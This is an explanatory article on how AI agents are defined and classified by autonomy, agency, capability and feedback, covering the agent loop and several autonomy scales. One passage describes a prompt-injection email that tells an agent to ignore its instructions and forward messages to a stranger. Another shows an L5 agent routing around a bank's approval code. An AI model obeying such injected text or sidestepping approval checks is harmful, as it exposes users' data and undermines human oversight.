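# Classifying AI agents by autonomy and feedback, and how widely they will be deployed

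## What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a software system that uses one or more AI models to take actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue the text it is given. The environment is whatever the agent observes and can change, such as a folder of files, a mailbox or the web. If a user asks about a bug in a program, a chatbot explains how to fix it, while a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, and edits again if the tests fail.

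AI agents differ in how much they do without a person. They also differ in whether the results of their actions feed into their next step, into the model's training, or into the world around them. People have never agreed on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the computer science of the 1970s. The paper argues that this causes practical problems, because researchers use the word both for a program that only calls a tool and for one that pursues a long objective by itself, and the two need quite different tests.

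### The cycle of a language-model agent

A language model on its own produces only text. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the ordinary software that turns this text into action by calling the model, running its tools and returning the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own machine, and other language-model agents work in much the same way. In the paper's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

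1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools with the parameters each one takes, a note on permissions and on the current folder, and finally the user's request, which sets the goal.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which generates either a message for the user or a tool call, meaning a request for one action. Here the model's output is a tool call for the command that prints the README.
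3. The scaffold runs the command. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The scaffold appends the result, as text, to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
5. The model generates its next output, which may be another tool call, such as an edit to the file. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, possibly hundreds of times.
6. The cycle stops when the output contains no tool call, only a message such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." Control returns to the user.

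In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and a new round begins with the entire history in the prompt. Codex makes each request to the model self-contained, so the model has no other record of what happened earlier. The history keeps growing, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once. When the history gets too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, so an agent that has run for a long time works partly from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

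The model receives tool results and the user's request in the same stream of text, which is a weakness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email with an order to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

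Every action passes through the scaffold, so developers can also use it to limit what the agent does. They often set a maximum number of rounds, as Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* advises. They can also make the scaffold hold certain tool calls until the user approves them. For example, a user of Anthropic's products can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

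### An email assistant in three versions

The word "agent" covers a wide range of systems. In *The AI agent spectrum*, published in his newsletter Interconnects on December 18, 2024, machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert sketched three versions of an assistant that handles a person's email.

The filing assistant reads each incoming message and sorts it, putting invoices in one folder and newsletters in another. (Lambert's simplest version also answers a few messages.) In each cycle, a message arrives, the model outputs a folder name, the scaffold moves the message there, and the agent stops.

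The calendar assistant answers mail and uses its user's calendar. Suppose a colleague asks to meet on Thursday. The model first calls a tool to look up Thursday, and the result shows that the day is full. It then looks up Friday. The agent writes a reply offering ten o'clock on Friday, and when the colleague accepts, it adds the meeting to the calendar. The number of steps can't be known in advance because it depends on what the agent finds.

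The all-accounts assistant acts across every account its user has, including bank and airline accounts. If it receives notice of a cancelled flight, it might buy another ticket, move the next day's meetings and write to the hotel before the user has seen the notice. Lambert placed the products of Lindy, a company he followed, somewhere between the middle and the top of this range.

The filing assistant's tools and running time are easy to determine, but Lambert noted that a simple command to clean up an inbox can have many second-order effects. For example, the assistant may delete a message that a lawyer asks for a year later.

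### What the definitions let in

Four systems are useful for testing any definition of an AI agent: a thermostat, a script that prints a company's payroll on the last day of each month, a chatbot that can search the web, and a coding agent.

The broadest definition in wide use comes from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts as an agent anything that people can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. For software, keystrokes and file contents are perceptions, and writing a file is an action. All four systems qualify. Russell and Norvig grant that a pocket calculator displaying "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =" also qualifies, though they add that viewing it as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. They intended the definition as "a tool for analyzing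 systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1997), Franklin and Graesser tried to separate agents from ordinary programs. They required an agent to act over time, to pursue its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later through its actions. The agenda can be one that a designer built in. A payroll script fails this test because printing paychecks does not normally change what it reads next month, and because it does nothing between runs. A thermostat passes because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, writing that "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." Their test concerns how a system connects to its surroundings and has little to do with how clever it is. An ordinary spell checker is not an agent by this test, but one that monitors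 typing and corrects errors as they occur might be. A nightly script that deletes old newsletters is a harder case than payroll, because tonight's deletions change what it finds tomorrow. It fails only because it does not run continuously.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as those that take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without their behavior having been specified in advance. The last condition excludes the payroll script. Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between "agents" and a model like GPT-4, so they treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the better it can reach complicated goals in complicated settings, adapting to the unexpected, while people supervise it little. A thermostat scores close to zero. Web search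 raises a chatbot's score somewhat by helping it adapt, and a coding agent scores higher still. The OECD has since used "agentic AI" to mean systems of several coordinated agents. A single, very independent agent would therefore be highly agentic under the white paper's definition but would not count as agentic AI under the OECD's.

Companies that sell agents define the term in their own ways. OpenAI's *Building agents*, its current guide for developers, defines an agent as an AI system that has instructions, guardrails and access to tools, and that takes action on the user's behalf. Read literally, this excludes any system without guardrails, which is surely not the intention. OpenAI adds that a system that only answers questions is not really an agent. This makes a chatbot with web search hard to classify, because it answers questions but also uses web search, which OpenAI lists as a tool.

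In April 2026, Anthropic defined an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. Its 2024 guide had already made this distinction, calling a system a workflow if a programmer had set out its steps in code. In the email example, the filing assistant is a workflow if the code always gets a folder name from the model and then moves the message. The calendar assistant, which finds Thursday full and tries Friday, is an agent.

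Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had defined an agent more broadly, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic chose this definition because it can see the tool calls that its customers' systems make but not how the customers built those systems, so it could not have told agents from workflows. The filing assistant counts as an agent under this definition. To interpret a figure for the number or share of "agents", readers need to know which definition it uses.

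| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll script | Chatbot with search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | yes | no | borderline | yes |
| Shavit and colleagues (a degree) | near zero | near zero | some | high |
| OpenAI, current guide | no | no | unclear | yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | no | no | if the model directs the search | yes |
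| Anthropic, February 2026 | no | no | yes | yes |

Some of these classifications come directly from the sources, such as Franklin and Graesser's of the thermostat and the payroll program. The others apply a source's definition to a case it did not discuss. All the definitions include the coding agent, but they differ on simpler systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and finds autonomy to be a key property of all of them, though this requires a generous reading of Russell and Norvig. Programmers often use a simpler definition. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of the word, settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," which is the cycle described above.

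### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the language about agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes this process as a series of steps. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state, so a run is recorded as S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next, and the aim of learning is to find a policy that maximizes the total reward over the long run. For the filing assistant, the state might be a new message together with the list of folders, and the action a choice of folder. The reward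 might be +1 if the user leaves the message there and −1 if the user moves it back. The reward is part of the environment because an agent that could set its own score could raise it without doing the task.

Sutton and Barto call the agent "the learner and decision maker." Most language-model agents make decisions but don't learn while they run. Their developers trained the model beforehand, often by reinforcement learning, and then stopped updating it. If an agent that files messages puts one in the wrong folder, it receives no reward signal, and its policy is the same after a thousand messages as after one. Its behavior can still change from one step to the next because the prompt changes.

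Lambert traces the use of the word "agent" for such systems to reinforcement learning, which used to be the way to study tasks made up of many dependent decisions and had "a monopoly on the idea of agents." Language models then proved able to do some of these tasks without being trained on them specifically, and systems that did the tasks were still called agents. Reinforcement learning became one of several ways to improve a model's performance on them. Developers kept learning out of the running system because further training of a language model is expensive and technically difficult, and because they didn't want the model's behavior to change unexpectedly. When Lambert wrote, the vast majority of them used a pinned version of a model for that second reason.

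His account fits machine learning better than it fits computer science as a whole. Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent, though it learns nothing. Russell and Norvig hold that a *rational* agent should learn from what it perceives, but their definition of an agent does not require it. The present usage therefore looks more like a return to an older, looser sense than a corruption of a strict one. Chai and Railton (2025) take a middle position in *Agency in Humans and AI*. They list learning as one of seven capacities that an agent can have to varying degrees, and they call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent with a low profile.

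### Lambert's request and his four questions

Lambert's complaint in 2024 was that the usual definition "encompasses way too much under one term." He wanted taxonomies that would separate kinds of agents, and he offered a rough spectrum of six steps, while conceding that it squeezed several axes into one, among them the number of applications an agent can reach and the restrictions on what it may do. He also pointed to an earlier framework for regulating reinforcement-learning systems, of which he was a co-author, whose key idea was to ask where feedback enters a system. Together these suggest a classification by autonomy and by feedback. The essay ended with four questions about the near future:

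1. Will developers train the models inside agents online, that is, while the agents are at work, or will they keep to pinned versions?
2. What will happen when agents built by different people meet and begin to deal with one another?
3. How should people manage open-ended agents? Booking a vacation has a clear end, and it is fairly clear what the developer intended. An agent that runs in the background forever, processing information and acting on it, has no such end.
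4. What will it feel like to use an agent? The chat models of the time began to reply within milliseconds and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, took minutes at most, but Lambert expected agents that would work for hours or days and notify the user when they had finished.

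## Autonomy, agency and capability

Classifying agents by autonomy requires separating it from two related properties, agency and capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's *autonomy* as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. *Agency* is the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. "Intention" here means whatever prompts an action, because some people deny that software can have real intentions. In practice, an agent has more agency when it has more tools and permissions. *Capability* is how well a system performs tasks when allowed to try, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks.

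Feng and colleagues use two examples to distinguish autonomy from agency. One agent can call only a calculator, but it runs all day in the background of an application and does large numbers of unsupervised calculations, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before continuing, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy.

The email-filing assistant can only move messages between folders, but it does so without asking. An assistant with access to all of a user's accounts that asks before every payment can do far more, so it has more agency but less autonomy. Capability is separate from both. Suppose two filing assistants have the same single tool and never consult their users, but one misfiles one message in a hundred and the other misfiles one in five. They have equal agency and autonomy, but only the first is capable enough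 to be worth using.

Many writers put autonomy and agency on a single scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), for example, describes agents as "more or less autonomous (or agentic)" and ranks them by how little input the user provides and how little code the developer writes. Feng and colleagues separate the two because a single scale doesn't distinguish between two ways to control an agent. A developer who worries about payments can remove the payment tool, which reduces agency and leaves the agent unable to pay for anything. The developer can instead make the agent ask before using the tool, which reduces autonomy and still allows payments, but only when somebody is there to approve them.

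Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, apply the distinction to actions that are hard to undo. Whether a person must approve a payment is a matter of autonomy, while the difficulty of reversing it is a matter of agency and stays the same whoever approved it. They grade agency by what an agent can access and change. The lowest grade covers only text that the user supplies, and the next adds local tools with no outside access. Above these come read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and finally changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and official filings. Sending an email is hard to place on this scale. Safin and Balta treat it as reversible for an agent that forwards documents to departments, because a recipient can notice a mistake and correct it. That is reasonable inside one organization, but it would not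 hold for a confidential letter sent to a stranger.

Safin and Balta also argue that the two properties constrain each other in practice. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so designers should limit the agent's reach to what its model can handle alone. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings is safer to run unsupervised than one that updates official records.

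### Other senses of autonomy

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" differently. In *Intelligent Agents*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives. Their example is the female sphex wasp, who digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar, drags it to the entrance and checks the burrow before pulling the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. Nobody supervises the wasp, but evolution supplied her plan and she can't learn that it is failing. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear relies less on its designer's knowledge. Russell and Norvig's later wording mentions "learning processes" as well as perception, and Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, report that many authors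 on the governance of agents still rely on that wording.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. This differs from Feng and colleagues' similar-sounding definition because a capacity can go unused. If an agent could run a whole project alone but its developer makes it ask before each step, it still has the capacity, but its autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense is low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels mix the two ideas. Most describe what a system "can" do, but one also requires the person in charge to remain engaged.

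*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the boundary of its capability, meaning the most complex class of tasks it completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. By this definition, an agent's autonomy can't change unless its capability does too.

An agent can be autonomous in one of these senses but not the other. A filing assistant might sort mail by rules its developer wrote, such as moving any message with "invoice" in the subject line, and run for years without anyone looking at it. It would have high autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense and almost none in Russell and Norvig's. If a supplier starts writing "bill" instead, the assistant will keep applying its rule and miss that supplier's messages, much as the wasp keeps dragging the caterpillar. Another assistant might start with no rules and learn entirely from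 where its user puts messages, but only suggest a folder and wait for a click. Russell and Norvig would consider it autonomous, while Feng and colleagues would place it near the bottom of their scale. Language-model agents such as the calendar assistant are harder to classify in Russell and Norvig's sense, because they respond to what they find but mostly don't learn while they run.

### The argument that autonomy is a design decision

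Feng and colleagues' definition supports their main claim, which is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The argument has three steps:

1. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement.
2. Developers can vary the user's involvement while the model, the tools and the environment stay the same.
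3. Therefore capability does not determine autonomy, and developers can decide it deliberately.

To support step 2, they describe five versions of one agent, one for each of their levels, L1 to L5. All five have the same model, which can operate a computer through its screen, and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. Each is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work and reads the reports, while the agent suggests search queries and summarizes pages on request. In the most autonomous version, the agent plans the research, analyzes the data and writes the report alone, and the user can only read its log or switch it off.

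The conclusion depends largely on the definition in step 1. Feng and colleagues adapted it from robotics, where autonomy usually means the *ability* to operate for a long time without a human operator, but they define it by how the agent is designed to operate. Anyone who keeps the older sense can accept the whole example and still reject the conclusion, so the disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. The new definition has the advantage of describing something a developer can deliberately change.

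Step 2 is easier to confirm. Scaffolds already hold certain tool calls until a user approves them, and *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) varied autonomy in an experiment. In the full-autonomy condition, an agent managed a conversation and sent its messages automatically while participants could only watch. In an intermediate condition, the agent relied on the participant's input when a privacy violation was possible.

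The five versions differ in more than autonomy, though. When the L4 version meets a login page, it asks the user for a password, while the L5 version has no way to ask and must find another source. The user is a resource for the agent as well as a check on it, so removing the user also reduces what the agent can reach.

### Objections and concessions

One objection is that developers don't have the final say over an agent's autonomy. Claude Code's default settings make users approve each action, but Anthropic found that experienced users increasingly let it run without manual approval. In a workplace, as *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out, the person who interacts with an agent may not be the one who chose its autonomy level or who is responsible for the consequences. For example, an employer might let an email assistant send replies without review, and the employee whose name is on them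 may have no say. Users can also approve actions without reading them, which removes most of the supervision without changing the design. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem. The objection shows that developers share the decision with employers and users, but not that capability determines autonomy.

A more serious difficulty is that some agents decide for themselves when to involve the user. Safin and Balta distinguish a *checkpoint*, a pause that always occurs at a certain step, from an *escalation*, a pause the agent starts when it judges that it shouldn't go on alone. A developer can impose a checkpoint on any model, but an escalation works only if the agent recognizes the cases that need a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, yet they could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their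 competence or when to defer to their owner. A developer who tells such an agent to ask when it is unsure may give it far more or far less autonomy than intended.

Feng and colleagues partly concede this. They leave open when an agent should consult its user, and say an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Their argument therefore works best for simple rules. A developer can make any agent ask before every action, before every payment, or never, but making it ask only when the user's judgment would help requires a capable model.

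Low capability can also make high autonomy useless. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. It will complete a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 82%. Safin and Balta argue that a task may need human approval with a weaker model but run safely without it on a stronger one. In their example, the designers of a document-forwarding agent considered having an expert review every item before the agent emailed it. Once the software that classified the documents had become accurate enough to justify the change, they dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert.

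Feng and colleagues reply that an agent of modest capability can still act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, as the calculator agent does. This is right, but it means the sensible level of autonomy depends on how capable the agent is relative to the difficulty of the task.

The same dependence appears in Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy. Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and Feng and colleagues wanted an alternative. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives more help in each round until the agent succeeds, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. The procedure therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. Two agents with identical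 rules for consulting their users could get different levels because one had a better model, and the same agent could get a different level if the evaluators changed the required success rate.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability and environment "can clearly influence autonomy." They also propose certificates from an outside body stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, tools or environment. Autonomy is therefore only partly independent of capability. Capability limits the levels of autonomy at which an agent works acceptably, and people choose among those levels. A developer can make a strong agent ask for input more often, but can't make a weak agent reliable by stopping it from asking.

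### Separate scores for capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil turn this relationship into a review procedure in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a task but still need approval first. Reviewers score each system separately on what it can do (C1 to C5) and what it may do (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what the system may do |
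|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1: recognize patterns and return a result when called | A1: carry out one limited task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | C2: reason well enough to help people decide | A2: give advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | C3: plan, call tools and complete tasks that people define | A3: act under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
| 4 | C4: work out and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | A4: pursue a goal within set limits, without approval of each step |
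| 5 | C5: run an entire operation, monitor it and adapt | A5: make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first score a system's capability. This score caps its permission level at A3 for a C3 system and A4 for a C4 system. They then consider how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

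ExxonMobil has deployed two systems at one autonomy level below the highest their capability allows. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It can plan and carry out the whole repair, which makes it C4, but it is limited to A3 because an unchecked repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The two cases illustrate how the scoring works, but they don't test whether it prevents accidents.

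The all-accounts assistant is also a C4 system, because it works out for itself the steps toward a goal, such as getting its user to Friday's meeting after an airline cancels the flight. At A4 it would buy a new ticket without asking. A user worried about paying for the wrong ticket could restrict it to A3, where it would choose a flight but wait for approval before buying. At A2 it would only recommend one. Its capability score is C4 at all three levels. The calendar assistant is C3, because it plans and calls tools to complete a task someone has defined. At A3 it could book a meeting that its user can easily cancel, but it would ask before doing anything harder to reverse.

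The filing assistant doesn't fit the framework well. It labels each message much as an image classifier labels a picture, so it is roughly C1, with an autonomy ceiling of A1. But A1 covers only tasks that a person explicitly starts, and the assistant sorts mail as it arrives. Scoring it C2 wouldn't help, because A2 permits only advice. Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their ceiling doesn't allow this.

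The difficulty arises because the permission levels combine agency with autonomy. Moving from A2 to A3 increases a system's agency by letting it act instead of only advising, while moving from A3 to A4 increases its autonomy by removing the person who supervises its actions. A mail filter needs very little agency but can often run safely with a great deal of autonomy, a combination that a single permission score cannot represent.

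## Scales that rank agents by autonomy

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before language models existed. Most scales for AI agents borrow from two older scales, one for underwater robots and one for cars.

### Underwater robots and cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that a person operates remotely. Nobody then knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone, so the question was how to divide the work between the operator and a computer. With one experimental system at MIT, an operator could record the movements for unscrewing a nut, start them with a button, and take back control by pulling the control stick.

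Their scale has ten levels. At level 1, the person makes every decision. At the next few levels, the computer lists the options or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6, it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

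In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. A navigation system can collect and analyze traffic data on its own but leave the choice of route to the driver.

The best-known scale today is J3016, the standard for cars from the engineering association SAE International. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, the driver does everything at Level 0. The car helps with one function at Level 1 and several at Level 2, but the driver stays engaged. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none under any conditions. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*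 that these levels depend on three things: who performs the harder driving tasks, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the car can drive. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the car can drive.

### Feng and colleagues' five levels

Feng and colleagues rank agents only by the role the user plays while the agent works. They classified the example products and research systems in the table themselves, as of June 2025.

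| Level and user's role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | the user | before any action the user did not ask for | direct all the work | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | both | often, to share progress and problems | edit the plan and the results, take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
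| L3, consultant | the agent, with the user's feedback | when it needs the user's knowledge or preferences | comment, pause the agent, ask for changes | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4, approver | the agent | when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential | approve or refuse, and choose beforehand what needs approval | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | the agent | never | read the logs, switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

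Suppose a user asks the all-accounts email assistant to move next week's trip to Chicago from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant has the same model, tools and permissions at every level of autonomy.

At L1, the user works out what has to change. She opens the airline's website and asks the assistant to compare the fares on the page. When she starts a message to the hotel, it suggests wording, but she sends the message herself. At L2, the assistant drafts a plan that covers the flight, the hotel, and messages to the people she was going to meet. She handles the flight herself and delegates the rest. If she sees it writing something clumsy to a client, she can finish that message herself.

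At L3, the assistant plans the whole change and does nearly all of it, but it asks whether she would rather leave early or pay more for a direct flight. If she dislikes a draft, she tells the assistant what to change, because she may have no way to edit it directly. At L4, the assistant picks the flight and asks her only to confirm the purchase or supply a code from her bank. She can also tell it beforehand to get her approval for messages to clients.

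At L5, the agent does everything without asking, and if the bank requires a code, it looks for another way to pay. The user might read in the log that it has told a client she will arrive at noon, but she can't tell it to say two o'clock instead. She can only switch it off, which might leave her with a flight on Tuesday and a hotel room on Thursday. Feng and colleagues list what should happen after a user switches an agent off as an open question.

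The boundary between L3 and L4 depends on the kind of question an agent asks. When writing a report, an L3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and L4 for work with many small decisions in which mistakes have minor consequences. They think the risks of L5 will usually outweigh its benefits, except for agents in closed environments such as simulations, and for tasks so complex that a user's help would make the result worse.

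The "user" in this scheme can also be another agent. If an L5 assistant hands the hotel booking to a second agent and directs its every step, the second agent is at L1, yet no person supervises either. A level therefore describes the relationship between an agent and its user, and a low level guarantees human oversight only if that user is a person.

### Other scales for AI agents

Lassiter and Bent sort these scales by what each one measures. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's role. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues rank them by the AI's role. They expected higher levels to become available as AI approached human-level general ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy scale for cars to rank agents by the tasks they can perform.

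In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) also bases a scale on one for cars. Mirsky considers machines that should sometimes refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to walk its owner into traffic, and uses the scale to work out what refusal would mean at each level. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues propose levels based on how much of what a program does is determined by the model.

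| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user is | Morris and colleagues: the AI is | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system can | Mirsky: the agent | Mitchell and colleagues: the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | absent | act only as its principal dictates | repeats a fixed routine | has no effect on what the program does next |
| 1 | an operator | a tool | do one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | supports a person's actions | chooses between branches of the program |
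| 2 | a collaborator | a consultant | do a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | does well-defined subtasks alone | chooses which function to run and how |
| 3 | a consultant | a collaborator | do most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand over | decides whether to continue |
| 4 | an approver | an expert | do all tasks in certain circumstances | works alone all the time, but a person can override it | writes and runs new code |
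| 5 | an observer | an agent | do all tasks without oversight | works alone in all conditions | – |

In Morris and colleagues' scale, a "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues use the word for the user of an agent that runs the project. A company that orders a "consultant-level" email assistant could therefore receive one that waits for questions or one that reorganizes a trip and asks about seat preferences. "Collaborator" also appears in both scales, at level 3 in the first and level 2 in the second.

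### Whether the scales agree

War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* noted that writers on military robots often propose levels of autonomy, and that these levels rarely match. The scales for AI agents have the same problem. Two scales can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders, so renumbering the levels would not reconcile them.

The two scales can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. If the user of the email-filing assistant can only watch it or switch it off, the assistant is at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It is at level 1 on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the model only chooses between branches of a program that someone else wrote. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs, but only when told to by a user who does all the planning, is at L1 on Feng and colleagues' scale and at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

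Translating levels between scales is therefore risky, even for experts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and required each to have at least "intermediate autonomy", which is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.3. The index matches this level to Feng and colleagues' L2, but L3 seems a closer match. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but needs its principal's input on critical decisions, and an L3 agent plans and carries out most tasks but consults its user. At L2, the agent and user share the work, and the user can take over at any time. This is closer to A.2, where the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control.

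Feng is an author of both works, so a simple misreading is unlikely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels mostly concern ability and Feng and colleagues' concern design, so an agent capable of A.3 might well run at L2. But neither level implies the other. For example, an agent that leaves half the work to its user could meet the requirement for L2 but not for A.3. The effect on the Index may be small, because the Index also required agents to make at least three tool calls on their own and to work without step-by-step instructions.

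Mirsky's scale is even harder to translate, because L3 requires an ability as well as freedom. An L3 agent must be able to recognize when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. *Agents of Chaos* put its agents at L2 because they lacked this ability, although they often acted alone. A low level on this scale can therefore describe an agent with a lot of freedom and poor judgment, so it does not necessarily mean low risk.

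### Finding an agent's level from its code

Cihon and colleagues rate agents without running them, which is cheap and avoids the harm an agent might do during a test. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and scored each application on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | conversation only | a fixed set of tools | any code |
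| Environment | limited internet access, memory and computing power | a container, which separates the agent from the rest of the machine | the machine itself and the internet |
| Orchestration | a fixed sequence of interactions | a flexible sequence with a maximum length | no maximum |
| Human in the loop | the agent always consults the user | the user decides when it stops | the agent never consults the user |
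| Observability | dashboards or explanations for users | logs | no logs |

Many of these scores come from settings in the code. AutoGen's human-input setting has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three levels in the fourth row. Three researchers rated ten applications, putting eight at the higher level for actions and seven at the higher level for human involvement. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which do not appear in AutoGen's settings.

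By Feng and colleagues' definitions, the first two attributes measure agency rather than autonomy. An application could move up this scale by gaining internet access, even if it consulted its user as often as before.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. AutoGen's settings support this objection. An agent on the "always" setting asks for input after every step, but if a developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay when nobody answers. The code then suggests close supervision even though the user may be away.

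Applications with several agents are harder to rate. Two of the ten, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each combine one subagent that needs a person with others that do not. Cihon and colleagues' rule puts such applications at the middle level for human involvement, yet the final ratings put Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRAG at the lower one. Cihon and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

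Most developers in the pilot kept AutoGen's default settings, so for many agents the framework's makers had in effect chosen much of the supervision that helps determine their level. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the defaults to run code outside a container.

### Finding an agent's level by helping it

Feng and colleagues' alternative, the assisted evaluation, gives an agent more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. The standby user, who can be a person or another AI, records every contribution, and evaluators use the record to assign the agent a level. Testing an agent down to L1 takes five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect.

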